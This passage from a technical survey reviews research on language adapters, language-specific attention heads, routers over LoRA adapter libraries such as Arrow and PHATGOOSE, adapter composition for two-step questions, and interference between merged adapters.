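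Most of mBERT's poor results with target adapters on XNLI come from Arabic and Swahili. In transfer from English, accuracy on Arabic was 62.7% with the English adapter but 38.7% with the Arabic one, where guessing would score 33%. Accuracy on Swahili was 47.7% with the English adapter and 37.4% with the Swahili one. Across the other eight languages, the English adapter was better by an average of only 0.7 points. Accuracy did not drop like this when the task adapter was trained with the Arabic adapter and then used with the Swahili one, or the reverse, so swapping language adapters may work only when their outputs happen to be compatible. In XLM-R, by contrast, replacing the English adapter with the Swahili one raised accuracy on Swahili from 59.0% to 65.2%.

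Kunz and Holmström conclude that language adapters do not act as "an impactful isolated language module", and they suspect that performance comes mostly from the frozen model's own multilingual ability. Nearly all their languages were in both models' training data, which may be why their results are less favourable than those for name recognition. However, Quechua, which was in neither model's training data, gained only 0.2 points from its own adapter in XLM-R.

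### Adapting an English model to four languages

A language adapter should have more to do in a model that has never learned the language. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer model on English Wikipedia and then trained separate adapters for German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. They froze the rest of the model except the vectors it uses to read and predict tokens, because it had no useful vectors for the new languages.

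To follow a prediction through the model, the researchers multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the output matrix, which gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. They counted how many of the top ten tokens belonged to the target language. Few did from the second layer until the last two layers, where the share rose abruptly. This pattern held for all four languages and for both LoRA and bottleneck adapters. Adding a little German to the original training data raised the share of German tokens in the middle layers but left the overall pattern the same.

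Alabi and colleagues infer that the adapted model develops its prediction in English and moves to the target language at the end. They acknowledge that their method only approximates what the middle layers represent. The pattern also depends on the base model. When they adapted mBERT to four languages it had not seen, including Amharic and Khmer, the target language already accounted for as much as 60% of the top ten tokens in the middle layers.

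They then switched off adapters and measured *perplexity*, the model's uncertainty about the next token (a perplexity of 20 is like choosing evenly among 20 tokens). Removing a single adapter usually made little difference, but removing either of the last two raised perplexity above 100 in every language. Removing three adjacent adapters from most other positions raised perplexity by less than 10 for German and French, and by up to 25 for Hebrew and Arabic, which differ more from English.

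The redundancy across most layers resembles what Houlsby and colleagues found for task adapters, but no single layer was critical in their experiment. The last language adapters may matter so much because they turn an English prediction into a German or Arabic one. As with the task adapters, part of the damage may come from giving the output matrix unfamiliar input.

### Testing for an isolated subspace

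An adapter spread over 24 layers could still be modular if it wrote to a part of the residual stream that the English model does not use. Alabi and colleagues tested this hypothesis in two stages.

They first looked for the coordinates that adaptation changes most. For each layer, they recorded activations for thousands of tokens with the adapters on and off, then ranked the stream's 1,024 coordinates by the difference between the two averages. Using only the top-ranked coordinates, probes of various sizes classified activations as adapted or unadapted with high accuracy. The task was easier for Hebrew and Arabic than for German and French.

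In the second stage, Alabi and colleagues set chosen coordinates of the adapters' outputs to zero and measured perplexity in the target language. If the adapters worked in an isolated subspace, only the top-ranked coordinates should matter. Zeroing those raised perplexity the most, but zeroing random coordinates, or even the lowest-ranked ones, also raised it substantially. They therefore reject the isolated-subspace hypothesis.

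The experiment is strong evidence that adapters don't write to an isolated set of coordinates, but they could still write to an isolated subspace, because a subspace need not line up with coordinates. Suppose an adapter wrote along a single direction that mixes all 1,024 coordinates equally. The English model might never use that direction, yet zeroing any random group of coordinates would still damage the adapter's signal. Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks were separable by directions but not by neurons, so this is a real possibility.

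Adapters seem to reuse the English model's structure, at least for German and French, which are closely related to English. Researchers found the two directions along which the English model's activations vary most across nouns, verbs, determiners and prepositions. When they plotted activations from the models adapted to German and French along the same two directions, the parts of speech were arranged in much the same way. The main directions in the adapted models also had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the English ones in almost every layer, whereas random directions in a space this large would typically have about 0.03.

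### Heads for English, Hindi and other languages

Multilingual models learn their languages without adapters, so any language-specific parts would have to form among their ordinary components. In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) looked for such heads in Aya-23-8B, a model trained on 23 languages. Naufil switched off the 384 heads in the last 12 layers one at a time and scored the model's answers to the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Naufil classified heads that affected only one language as English-specific or Hindi-specific, those that affected both as language-agnostic, and the rest as miscellaneous.

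The labels are not reliable evidence of specialisation. Only 12 heads are listed as affecting neither language, so a change in one or two answers was probably enough to count as an effect. Naufil reports no comparison with random heads and does not test the proposal to delete a whole set of heads for an unwanted language.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, ran a better-controlled test on the same model and two others. They used gradients, much as Michel and colleagues did, to estimate how much removing each head would raise the model's loss on Wikipedia text in a given language. They selected the 2% of heads with the highest estimates for each language, excluded those that ranked highly in every language, and removed the remaining selected heads together. The table gives Aya-23-8B's perplexity on four of the languages.

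| Language | Intact model | Without random heads | Without the language's own heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Hindi | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 |
| Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Greek | 6.66 | 6.78 | 8.04 |

Performance in almost every language fell most when its own heads were removed, rather than another language's. This compares each language with itself, so differences in how fragile the languages are cannot explain the result. Most of the important heads were in the lower layers, which Naufil did not search.

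The heads also influence which language a model writes in. Mistral 7B often summarised non-English news articles in English, and wrote in the correct language for only 35% of Vietnamese articles and 67% of Spanish ones. After Liu and colleagues switched off 5% of its heads, chosen for their importance to English, both figures rose to 100%.

Other heads are important for every language. In Aya-23-8B, about 1% of heads ranked in the top 4% for all languages. Removing them lowered the average score for summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 and sometimes produced repetitive or meaningless text. Removing random heads lowered the score only to 77.7.

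### Heads that carry content into the output language

Patel and colleagues divided heads by operation. Retrieval heads copy text from the prompt, but a model answering in Swahili from an English document has to express what it finds in another language. The researchers hid an English sentence in a long English text, asked about it in another language, and used a separate language model to match each word of the answer to its English counterpart. Their *retrieval-transition score* for a head h is

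$$\mathrm{RTS}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{the head's largest attention weight at step } t \text{ is on a match for the token produced}\bigr]$$

where N is the number of tokens evaluated and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition holds. For heads that serve English output, the hidden sentence was in Chinese. The matching was imperfect, with about a third of the English–Chinese links wrong in a human check, but using a different model for it changed only two of the top 25 heads for Chinese.

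In Qwen 2.5 7B, retrieval-transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while the strongest retrieval heads were concentrated near the end. The top 15 of each kind shared between zero and six heads, depending on the language. Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads at a time on tasks that used the same language throughout. The table gives averages across languages for MGSM (school mathematics), MMLU-ProX (exam questions) and MLQA (finding answers in a passage). MGSM and MMLU-ProX scores are accuracies in per cent, and MLQA scores are F1.

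| Task and model | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| MGSM, Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| MMLU-ProX, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| MMLU-ProX, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| MLQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| MLQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |

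Masking retrieval-transition heads reduced performance the most in every row. With 50 heads masked, the difference between the two kinds of heads shrank in most cases, and it disappeared for Qwen on a second passage-reading test.

The heads are clearly necessary, but they may have a broader function than their name suggests. Masking the English heads lowered Llama's score on English mathematics from 73.2% to 3.6%, although that task involves no other language. To explain this, Patel and colleagues propose that models reason in a space independent of the output language and need these heads to turn the result into words. Alternatively, the heads could just support coherent writing, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found. On German exam questions that Qwen got wrong under both kinds of masking, 64% of its answers were incoherent with retrieval-transition heads masked and 13%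 with retrieval heads masked.

The rankings of retrieval-transition heads for different languages were strongly correlated, so these heads are not separate modules for separate languages either. The researchers did not test whether masking the heads identified for German leaves performance in English intact.

### Separating the language of a sentence from its meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, separated choosing the output language from preserving meaning. They gave models five example translations and corrupted them in one of two ways. Replacing the translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages hid which language to write in. Replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language hid that the task was translation. They then patched each head's average output from intact prompts into the corrupted ones, and so identified *language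 heads* in the first case and *translation heads* in the second.

In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads of each kind shared about 23% of their members (an overlap of 0.13). The same heads stood out in all 20 translation directions. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, averaged over 56 directions, the leading heads in Llama 3.1 8B had much larger effects on matching translations than on copying within a language or on mismatched sentence pairs.

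When Lasnier and colleagues removed language heads amounting to 1% of all heads, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating from English and mixed several languages in one sentence. Removing translation heads caused a more gradual decline, in which the model repeated source text and translated poorly. When translating into English, the model still wrote English whichever heads they removed, and removing translation heads did more harm than removing language heads. English seems to be the default, which the language heads have to override.

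The researchers also added the average outputs of about 1% of heads of each kind to a prompt that contained only a sentence, with no instruction or examples. The model then translated the sentence about as well as it did when given an instruction. The outputs of translation heads worked almost as well when they came from a different language pair, except for low-resource languages such as Wolof. The outputs of the top language head were similar when two translation directions had the same target language and mostly unrelated otherwise.

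### Adapters and heads as language modules

A language adapter has its own weights, but its function is not very specific to its language, since the source language's adapter often works about as well. Gemma's language heads, by contrast, serve every translation direction, but the vectors they write differ by target language. As with function vectors, these vectors are the language-specific part, rather than the heads that write them. Liu and colleagues' results are the main evidence that some heads also matter more to one language than to others.

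The two kinds of experiment may have given different results partly because the base models had already learned different languages. Adapters added little to XLM-R, which had learned most of the test languages in training, while the English model could not produce German or Arabic without its last two adapters. Multilingual training also seems to change where in the model a language becomes visible, since target-language tokens appeared in mBERT's middle layers and retrieval-transition heads are also in the middle layers. No one has yet tested whether a language adapter works by changing the output of a model's language heads. Such a test would show whether the two methods have found parts of the same mechanism.

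## Libraries of adapters with a router

In the language adapter experiments, researchers chose which adapter to attach. With a larger collection, a *router* can make that choice for each task or even each token. An ordinary model can signal a task internally through function vectors, but a router's choices are explicit and researchers can remove them. The simplest way to remove routing is to average all the adapters into one, so that every input passes through the same weights. If tasks benefit from distinct pathways, routing should work better than averaging.

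### Learning skills that tasks share

Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, proposed Polytropon, which learns the adapters and the routing together. It assumes that many tasks draw on a few skills. Each layer has a small inventory of adapters, one per skill, and a table Z with a row for each task and a column for each skill. The entry z_ij is 1 if task i uses skill j and 0 if it does not. The weights for task i are

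$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{ik}}\,\Phi_j$$

where θ₀ are the base model's weights and Φ_j is the change that skill j makes to them. A task with two active skills therefore gets the average of two adapters. During training, the entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, which lets gradients adjust the table, much as they adjusted the gates that Voita and colleagues put on attention heads.

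On a benchmark of 160 language tasks, Polytropon learned new tasks from a few examples better than models with one shared adapter or a separate adapter per task. Ponti and colleagues also tested the method with a non-transformer network on a grid-world game whose levels require known skills. The version that learned its own table needed fewer attempts to master the game than a version given the true skills. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the learned skills match the ones a person would name.

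One explanation for Polytropon's success is that a new task can recombine existing skills. Caccia, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* by removing the routing after the first stage of training, averaging all the adapters into one, and fine-tuning it on a few examples of each new task. They also tested multi-head routing, a finer version of Polytropon that splits each adapter into blocks and chooses a separate mixture for each block. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on two sets of new tasks. The first column gives accuracy in per cent, and the second gives Rouge-L, a score for how closely a text matches a reference.

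| Method | T0 tasks | Super-Natural Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Polytropon | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Polytropon, averaged before fine-tuning | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Multi-head routing | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Multi-head routing, averaged before fine-tuning | 69.1 | 68.5 |

Averaging made almost no difference, so the new tasks did not need separate pathways. Routing did matter earlier, during training. When the researchers assigned adapters to examples at random, the final accuracy on the T0 tasks was no better than with one adapter. Learned routing seems to help by reducing conflict between tasks. With multi-head routing, the gradients of different tasks pointed in more similar directions than with Polytropon or a single adapter, so an update for one task was less likely to harm another.

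The adapters were not interchangeable, however. Without further training, the average of the multi-head adapters scored 48.0% on the T0 tasks, compared with 56.5% for a model trained with one adapter. After 1,000 more steps on the original training tasks, the averaged adapter scored 58.0%. In an 11-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions, the average scored higher than the single adapter even without the extra training, at 63.5% against 61.2%.

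Caccia and colleagues also froze the adapters and trained only the mixing weights on each new task. Multi-head routing, which mixes blocks of adapters, still scored 68.3% on the T0 tasks, which supports the idea that a new task can reuse old parts. Polytropon, which mixes whole adapters, scored 66.4% under the same restriction, about the same as a single adapter after full fine-tuning. Blocks therefore recombined better than whole adapters, but they are harder to interpret as skills.

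### Arrow: routing by an adapter's weights

Polytropon needs data from all the tasks at once, but people usually train and share adapters separately. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, designed a router called Arrow for this case. AdapterFusion learns its weights from examples of the target task, whereas Arrow needs only the adapters' own weights. At each layer, it works as follows:

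1. For each LoRA update BA, find the unit vector v that the update stretches the most. This is the top right singular vector of BA.
2. When a token's vector x arrives, give each adapter the score |v · x|. The sign does not matter, because −v would serve as well as v.
3. Keep the k adapters with the highest scores and turn those scores into weights with a softmax.
4. Average the chosen adapters' A matrices and B matrices with these weights, and apply the resulting adapter to x.

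Suppose there are three adapters of rank one, with A₁ = (3, 4, 0), A₂ = (0, 0, 2) and A₃ = (4, −3, 0). An update of rank one stretches only the direction of its A, so the three vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). For a token with x = (1, 2, −1.2), the scores are 2.2, 1.2 and 0.4. With k = 2, Arrow keeps the first two adapters and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The combined update is

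$$(0.73B_1 + 0.27B_2)(0.73A_1 + 0.27A_2) \approx 0.53\,B_1A_1 + 0.07\,B_2A_2 + 0.20\,(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

The last two products connect what one adapter reads to what the other writes. Neither adapter learned these connections in training.

Arrow assumes that an adapter responds most strongly to inputs from its own task. Ostapenko and colleagues found evidence for this by training 256 adapters, one per task, and testing Arrow on the same tasks. Arrow performed almost as well as a router that always picks the task's own adapter, so an adapter's weights contain enough information to identify the inputs it suits.

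### PHATGOOSE: learned gates

Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization*, asked each adapter's creator to do a little more work. After training an adapter, the creator freezes it and trains one extra vector g for 100 steps on the same data. This vector controls a gate between 0 and 1:

$$h = Wx + \sigma(g^\top x)\,BAx$$

The gate learns to open for activations on which the adapter is useful. PHATGOOSE later collects the gate vectors g from all the adapters and uses them as a router. It standardises the activation x and each g, scores every adapter by their dot product, keeps the top two and adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax. Like Arrow, it chooses separately for each token and layer. Because it mixes the adapters' outputs rather than their matrices, it creates no products such as B₁A₂.

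### When routing beats averaging

Yadav, Raffel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Model MoErging*, note that researchers have rarely compared such routers with one another and often test them under different conditions. The Ostapenko and Muqeeth groups each compared their router with a plain average of the same adapters, on tasks that had no adapter of their own. The table gives the average scores in per cent. Ostapenko and colleagues tested Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, and Muqeeth and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. For the libraries of ten adapters, Ostapenko and colleagues clustered their 256 tasks by the similarity of their adapters' weights and trained one new adapter per cluster.

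| Model and test | Adapters | Average | Arrow | PHATGOOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, ten tasks | 256 | 64.8 | 66.6 | – |
| Phi-2, ten tasks | 10 | 67.1 | 67.4 | – |
| Mistral, ten tasks | 256 | 61.9 | 64.4 | – |
| Mistral, ten tasks | 10 | 64.6 | 63.9 | – |
| T5, T0 tasks | 36 | 45.4 | 55.1 | 56.9 |
| T5, BIG-bench Hard | 36 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| T5, BIG-bench Lite | 36 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 37.3 |
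| T5, BIG-bench Hard | 166 | 34.6 | 30.6 | 35.6 |
| T5, BIG-bench Lite | 166 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 35.2 |

Routing improved scores by about two points in the two libraries of 256 single-task adapters and made little difference with ten broader adapters. Averaging the ten worked better than using Arrow with all 256, so grouping related tasks during training helped at least as much as choosing between adapters afterwards. On the T0 tasks, both routers beat averaging by about ten points or more. On the two BIG-bench collections, PHATGOOSE scored within 1.3 points of averaging, and Arrow always scored lower.

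Arrow may have done badly there because of the adapters' rank. Muqeeth and colleagues used rank 16 and Ostapenko and colleagues used rank 4, and a single direction describes a higher-rank update less well. *SpectR* (2025) tests this idea with a router that uses all the directions, which amounts to scoring each adapter by the length of its output, ‖BAx‖. According to *SEQR* (2025), SpectR routes more accurately than Arrow and performs better on the tasks, but needs more computation. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reports that SpectR still generally does worse than methods that use information about the whole task.

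Better routing was possible on BIG-bench. When Muqeeth and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best adapter for each dataset, the model scored 6 to 11 points higher than with PHATGOOSE. Part of that advantage is luck, because the top scorer among 166 adapters on a given test will usually owe some of its score to chance. PHATGOOSE also did not depend on finding the best adapter, since its accuracy had little relation to how closely its choices matched that adapter (a correlation of −0.2). On the inference task CB, it used many different adapters across the layers, almost never the best one, and still scored 10 points higher than the best one did. Its pathways for new tasks were thus mixtures of adapters, with no single adapter serving as the module for a task.

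A newer experiment suggests that much of an adapter's benefit has little to do with its task. In *JevSoup*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested routers on 14 multiple-choice tasks, each with its own adapter. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 64.1% without adapters and 72.4% with two random ones, although a random pair includes the task's own adapter only one time in seven. The model scored 72.7% with Arrow and 75.3% with the best router, which matches each question to written descriptions of the adapters. Two random adapters therefore provided about three-quarters of the gain achieved with the best router. Most of the adapters probably teach the model something general, such as how to handle multiple-choice questions.

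For each of these libraries, researchers trained all the adapters the same way. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that methods for combining adapters face further problems with public collections, where poor documentation makes it hard even to decide which adapters to include.

### Two adapters for a two-step question

A new task might need two adapters in sequence, with the second using the first one's result. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this with invented facts. One adapter learned who is married to whom (Narik's spouse is Frosk), and the other learned where people live (Frosk lives in Mumbai). They then combined the adapters and asked where Narik's spouse lives.

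The experiments covered six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With Arrow, accuracy on the two-step questions stayed below 10% in all six, even though the prompt told the model to reason step by step. Plain averaging was generally worse. An adapter trained directly on the two-step questions scored 100%, so a single adapter could store the answers.

The failure may not come from dividing the facts between two adapters. Chen and colleagues also trained a single adapter on both sets of facts, and on questions with made-up names and places it scored 0% in five models and 3% in the sixth. The models apparently could not combine newly learned facts even when one adapter contained all of them. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers mention step-by-step prompts only for the combined adapters.

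Adding worked examples about other, made-up people to the training data changed the result. The answers in these examples first named the spouse, then said where the spouse lives. The table shows the range of accuracy with Arrow across the six models, on questions about real people and places with invented relationships.

| Examples added to the adapters' training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0–8.8 |
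| Single facts and two-step answers without reasoning, in both adapters | 1.0–11.8 |
| Single facts and worked two-step answers, in one adapter | 8.8–35.3 |
| Single facts and worked two-step answers, in both adapters | 73.5–95.1 |
| The same, but with other pairs of relations | 43.1–92.2 |

Once a model has written "Frosk", answering the rest of the question requires only a single fact, which is stored in the second adapter. The adapters can therefore contribute to a joint answer if the model writes out the intermediate result, but they must be trained on that format. Chen and colleagues conclude that combining adapters works only when their training data already resembles the new task. The resemblance can be fairly loose, since examples with other relations also helped a great deal.

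*Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a router that could use this approach more directly. It treats adapters as tools and combines them mainly across reasoning steps, so one adapter's written output can become the next one's input. Chen and colleagues' proof covers adapters working in parallel, so it would not apply to such a system. *JevSoup*, by contrast, does not answer their criticism, because every task in its tests had its own adapter.

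### Why adding updates gives a mixture

The proof concerns a transformer with one layer, one attention head and a very wide MLP block, in which training changes only the MLP block's output matrix W. Suppose the first adapter changes the model's answer for Narik's spouse to Frosk. Let φ₁ be the neurons' activations on the question about Narik's spouse, and let e_word be a vector with a 1 in the entry for that word and zeros elsewhere. Under a standard penalty on large weights, the smallest update that changes the answer is

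$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{(e_{Frosk} - e_{old\ spouse})\,\varphi_1^\top}{\lVert\varphi_1\rVert^2}$$

This update works like an entry in a lookup table. The closer the current activations are to φ₁, the more it raises the score for "Frosk" and lowers the score for the old answer. The second adapter has the same form but uses φ₂, the activations from the question of where Frosk lives.

The two-step question produces activations φ that partly resemble both, because it contains Narik and both relations. Adding the two updates changes the output by

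$$(\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\varphi = a\,(e_{Frosk} - e_{old\ spouse}) + b\,(e_{Mumbai} - e_{old\ city})$$

where a and b measure the resemblance to φ₁ and φ₂. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the model raises "Frosk" by 0.5 and "Mumbai" by 0.4. Both are answers to parts of the question, but only Mumbai is correct. A composition would first find Frosk and then look up Frosk's city. Here both adapters read the same activations at the same moment, so the second never receives the first one's answer.

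Giving the second adapter more weight would fix this example but not the underlying problem. Suppose that adapter also stores the fact that Dabix lives in Lima. The question about Narik doesn't identify Frosk, so the adapter raises "Mumbai" and "Lima" by about the same amount. Arrow has the same problem because its weights apply to a whole adapter and cannot select one fact inside it.

The proof has a large gap, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because real models have many layers. An adapter in an early layer could write "Frosk" into the residual stream, and an adapter in a later layer could read it, as induction heads use the output of a previous-token head. The proof does not rule this out. The low accuracy in the six full-sized models is the evidence that it rarely happens.

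In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on slightly longer versions, then tested the combination on still longer ones. Accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics fell from 68% without adapters to 34% with averaging and 27% with Arrow. They suspect that the training examples, which contained only written reasoning, suppressed the model's tendency to solve problems with code. If so, each adapter alone might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and the result is weak evidence about composition.

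### Interference and orthogonal adapters

Adapters can also reduce one another's performance on tasks that need no composition. Researchers call this *interference* and often attribute it to adapter updates that overlap in direction. If overlap were the main cause, making the updates orthogonal should prevent interference.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested whether making adapters orthogonal helps them combine in an image generator. They trained an adapter for each of 30 concepts, such as a particular object, and generated images from every pair. To make two adapters exactly orthogonal, they used random masks so that only one adapter contributed to each output coordinate. The images did not combine the concepts any better. People preferred plain addition in 81.3% of comparisons, mostly because the masks lowered image quality.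 Against a control with similar masks that could overlap, people preferred the orthogonal adapters in only 52.7% of comparisons. The result may not carry over to language models, but it shows that preventing direct overlap between adapters does not ensure that their meanings combine.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain average of language-model adapters for different subjects with a merging rule that averages their directions and sizes separately. The two rules gave almost identical results, and the angle between two adapters' updates only weakly predicted how well the adapters worked together. The researchers suggest that interference comes from later nonlinear processing. Their evidence is thin because the merged models answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the test questions correctly, which left little room to detect differences between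 methods.

Weight geometry still has some value as a guide, although it does not explain most interference. After choosing two adapters, *JevSoup* removes the part of the second update that acts on the same input directions as the first. This raised the Qwen3 model's accuracy slightly, from 74.6% to 75.3%. Weight geometry also helped Ostapenko and colleagues predict which tasks would benefit from training together. The average of ten adapters scored 67.1% when they grouped tasks by adapter similarity and 66.4% when they grouped them at random.

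### Training only what a new adapter reads

Instead of changing the adapters, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, trained the connections between them. Their method, READ, stacks all the A matrices and all the B matrices and puts a small matrix G in between:

$$\Delta W = B_{stack}\,G\,A_{stack}$$

If G is the identity matrix, this is the sum of the adapters. Otherwise, the block G_ij passes what adapter j reads to what adapter i writes. When developers add a new adapter, READ freezes everything already in place and trains only the new adapter's row of blocks. The new adapter can use the directions that old adapters read, but it cannot send its own input through their outputs. Developers can then merge the whole update into the model, so it needs no router.

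Li and colleagues added up to six adapters one at a time and compared READ with 14 merging methods. The table shows average scores for Llama 3.2 3B, where 1 is perfect. The third column uses whichever merging method did best for each sequence of additions.

| Test suite | READ | Best merging method | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 0.823 | 0.631 | 0.016 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.783 | 0.605 | 0.547 |
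| Domain tasks | 0.887 | 0.846 | 0.695 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 0.445 | 0.459 | 0.392 |

Across this model and a Qwen3 model, READ beat the best merging method in 24 of 32 sequences, and all eight losses were on BIG-bench Hard. Plain averaging failed almost completely on GLUE, so its good results in other libraries do not extend to every set of adapters.

Each time READ adds an adapter, it trains on data from all the old tasks as well as the new one. This gives it an important advantage in this comparison, since most merging methods work without such training. READ probably needs the old data because the new adapter runs on every input and could worsen performance on the old tasks, even though their own adapters stay frozen.

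The evidence for the read-only rule itself is weak. When Li and colleagues varied the direction of the connections and how they factored the adapters, all six versions scored within 0.017 of one another. Training some connections on data from all the tasks seems to matter more than their direction. The merged model also scored 0.064 higher on average than an ideal router that chose among the same adapters, so with data from every task, one shared pathway could do better than a correct choice between separate ones.
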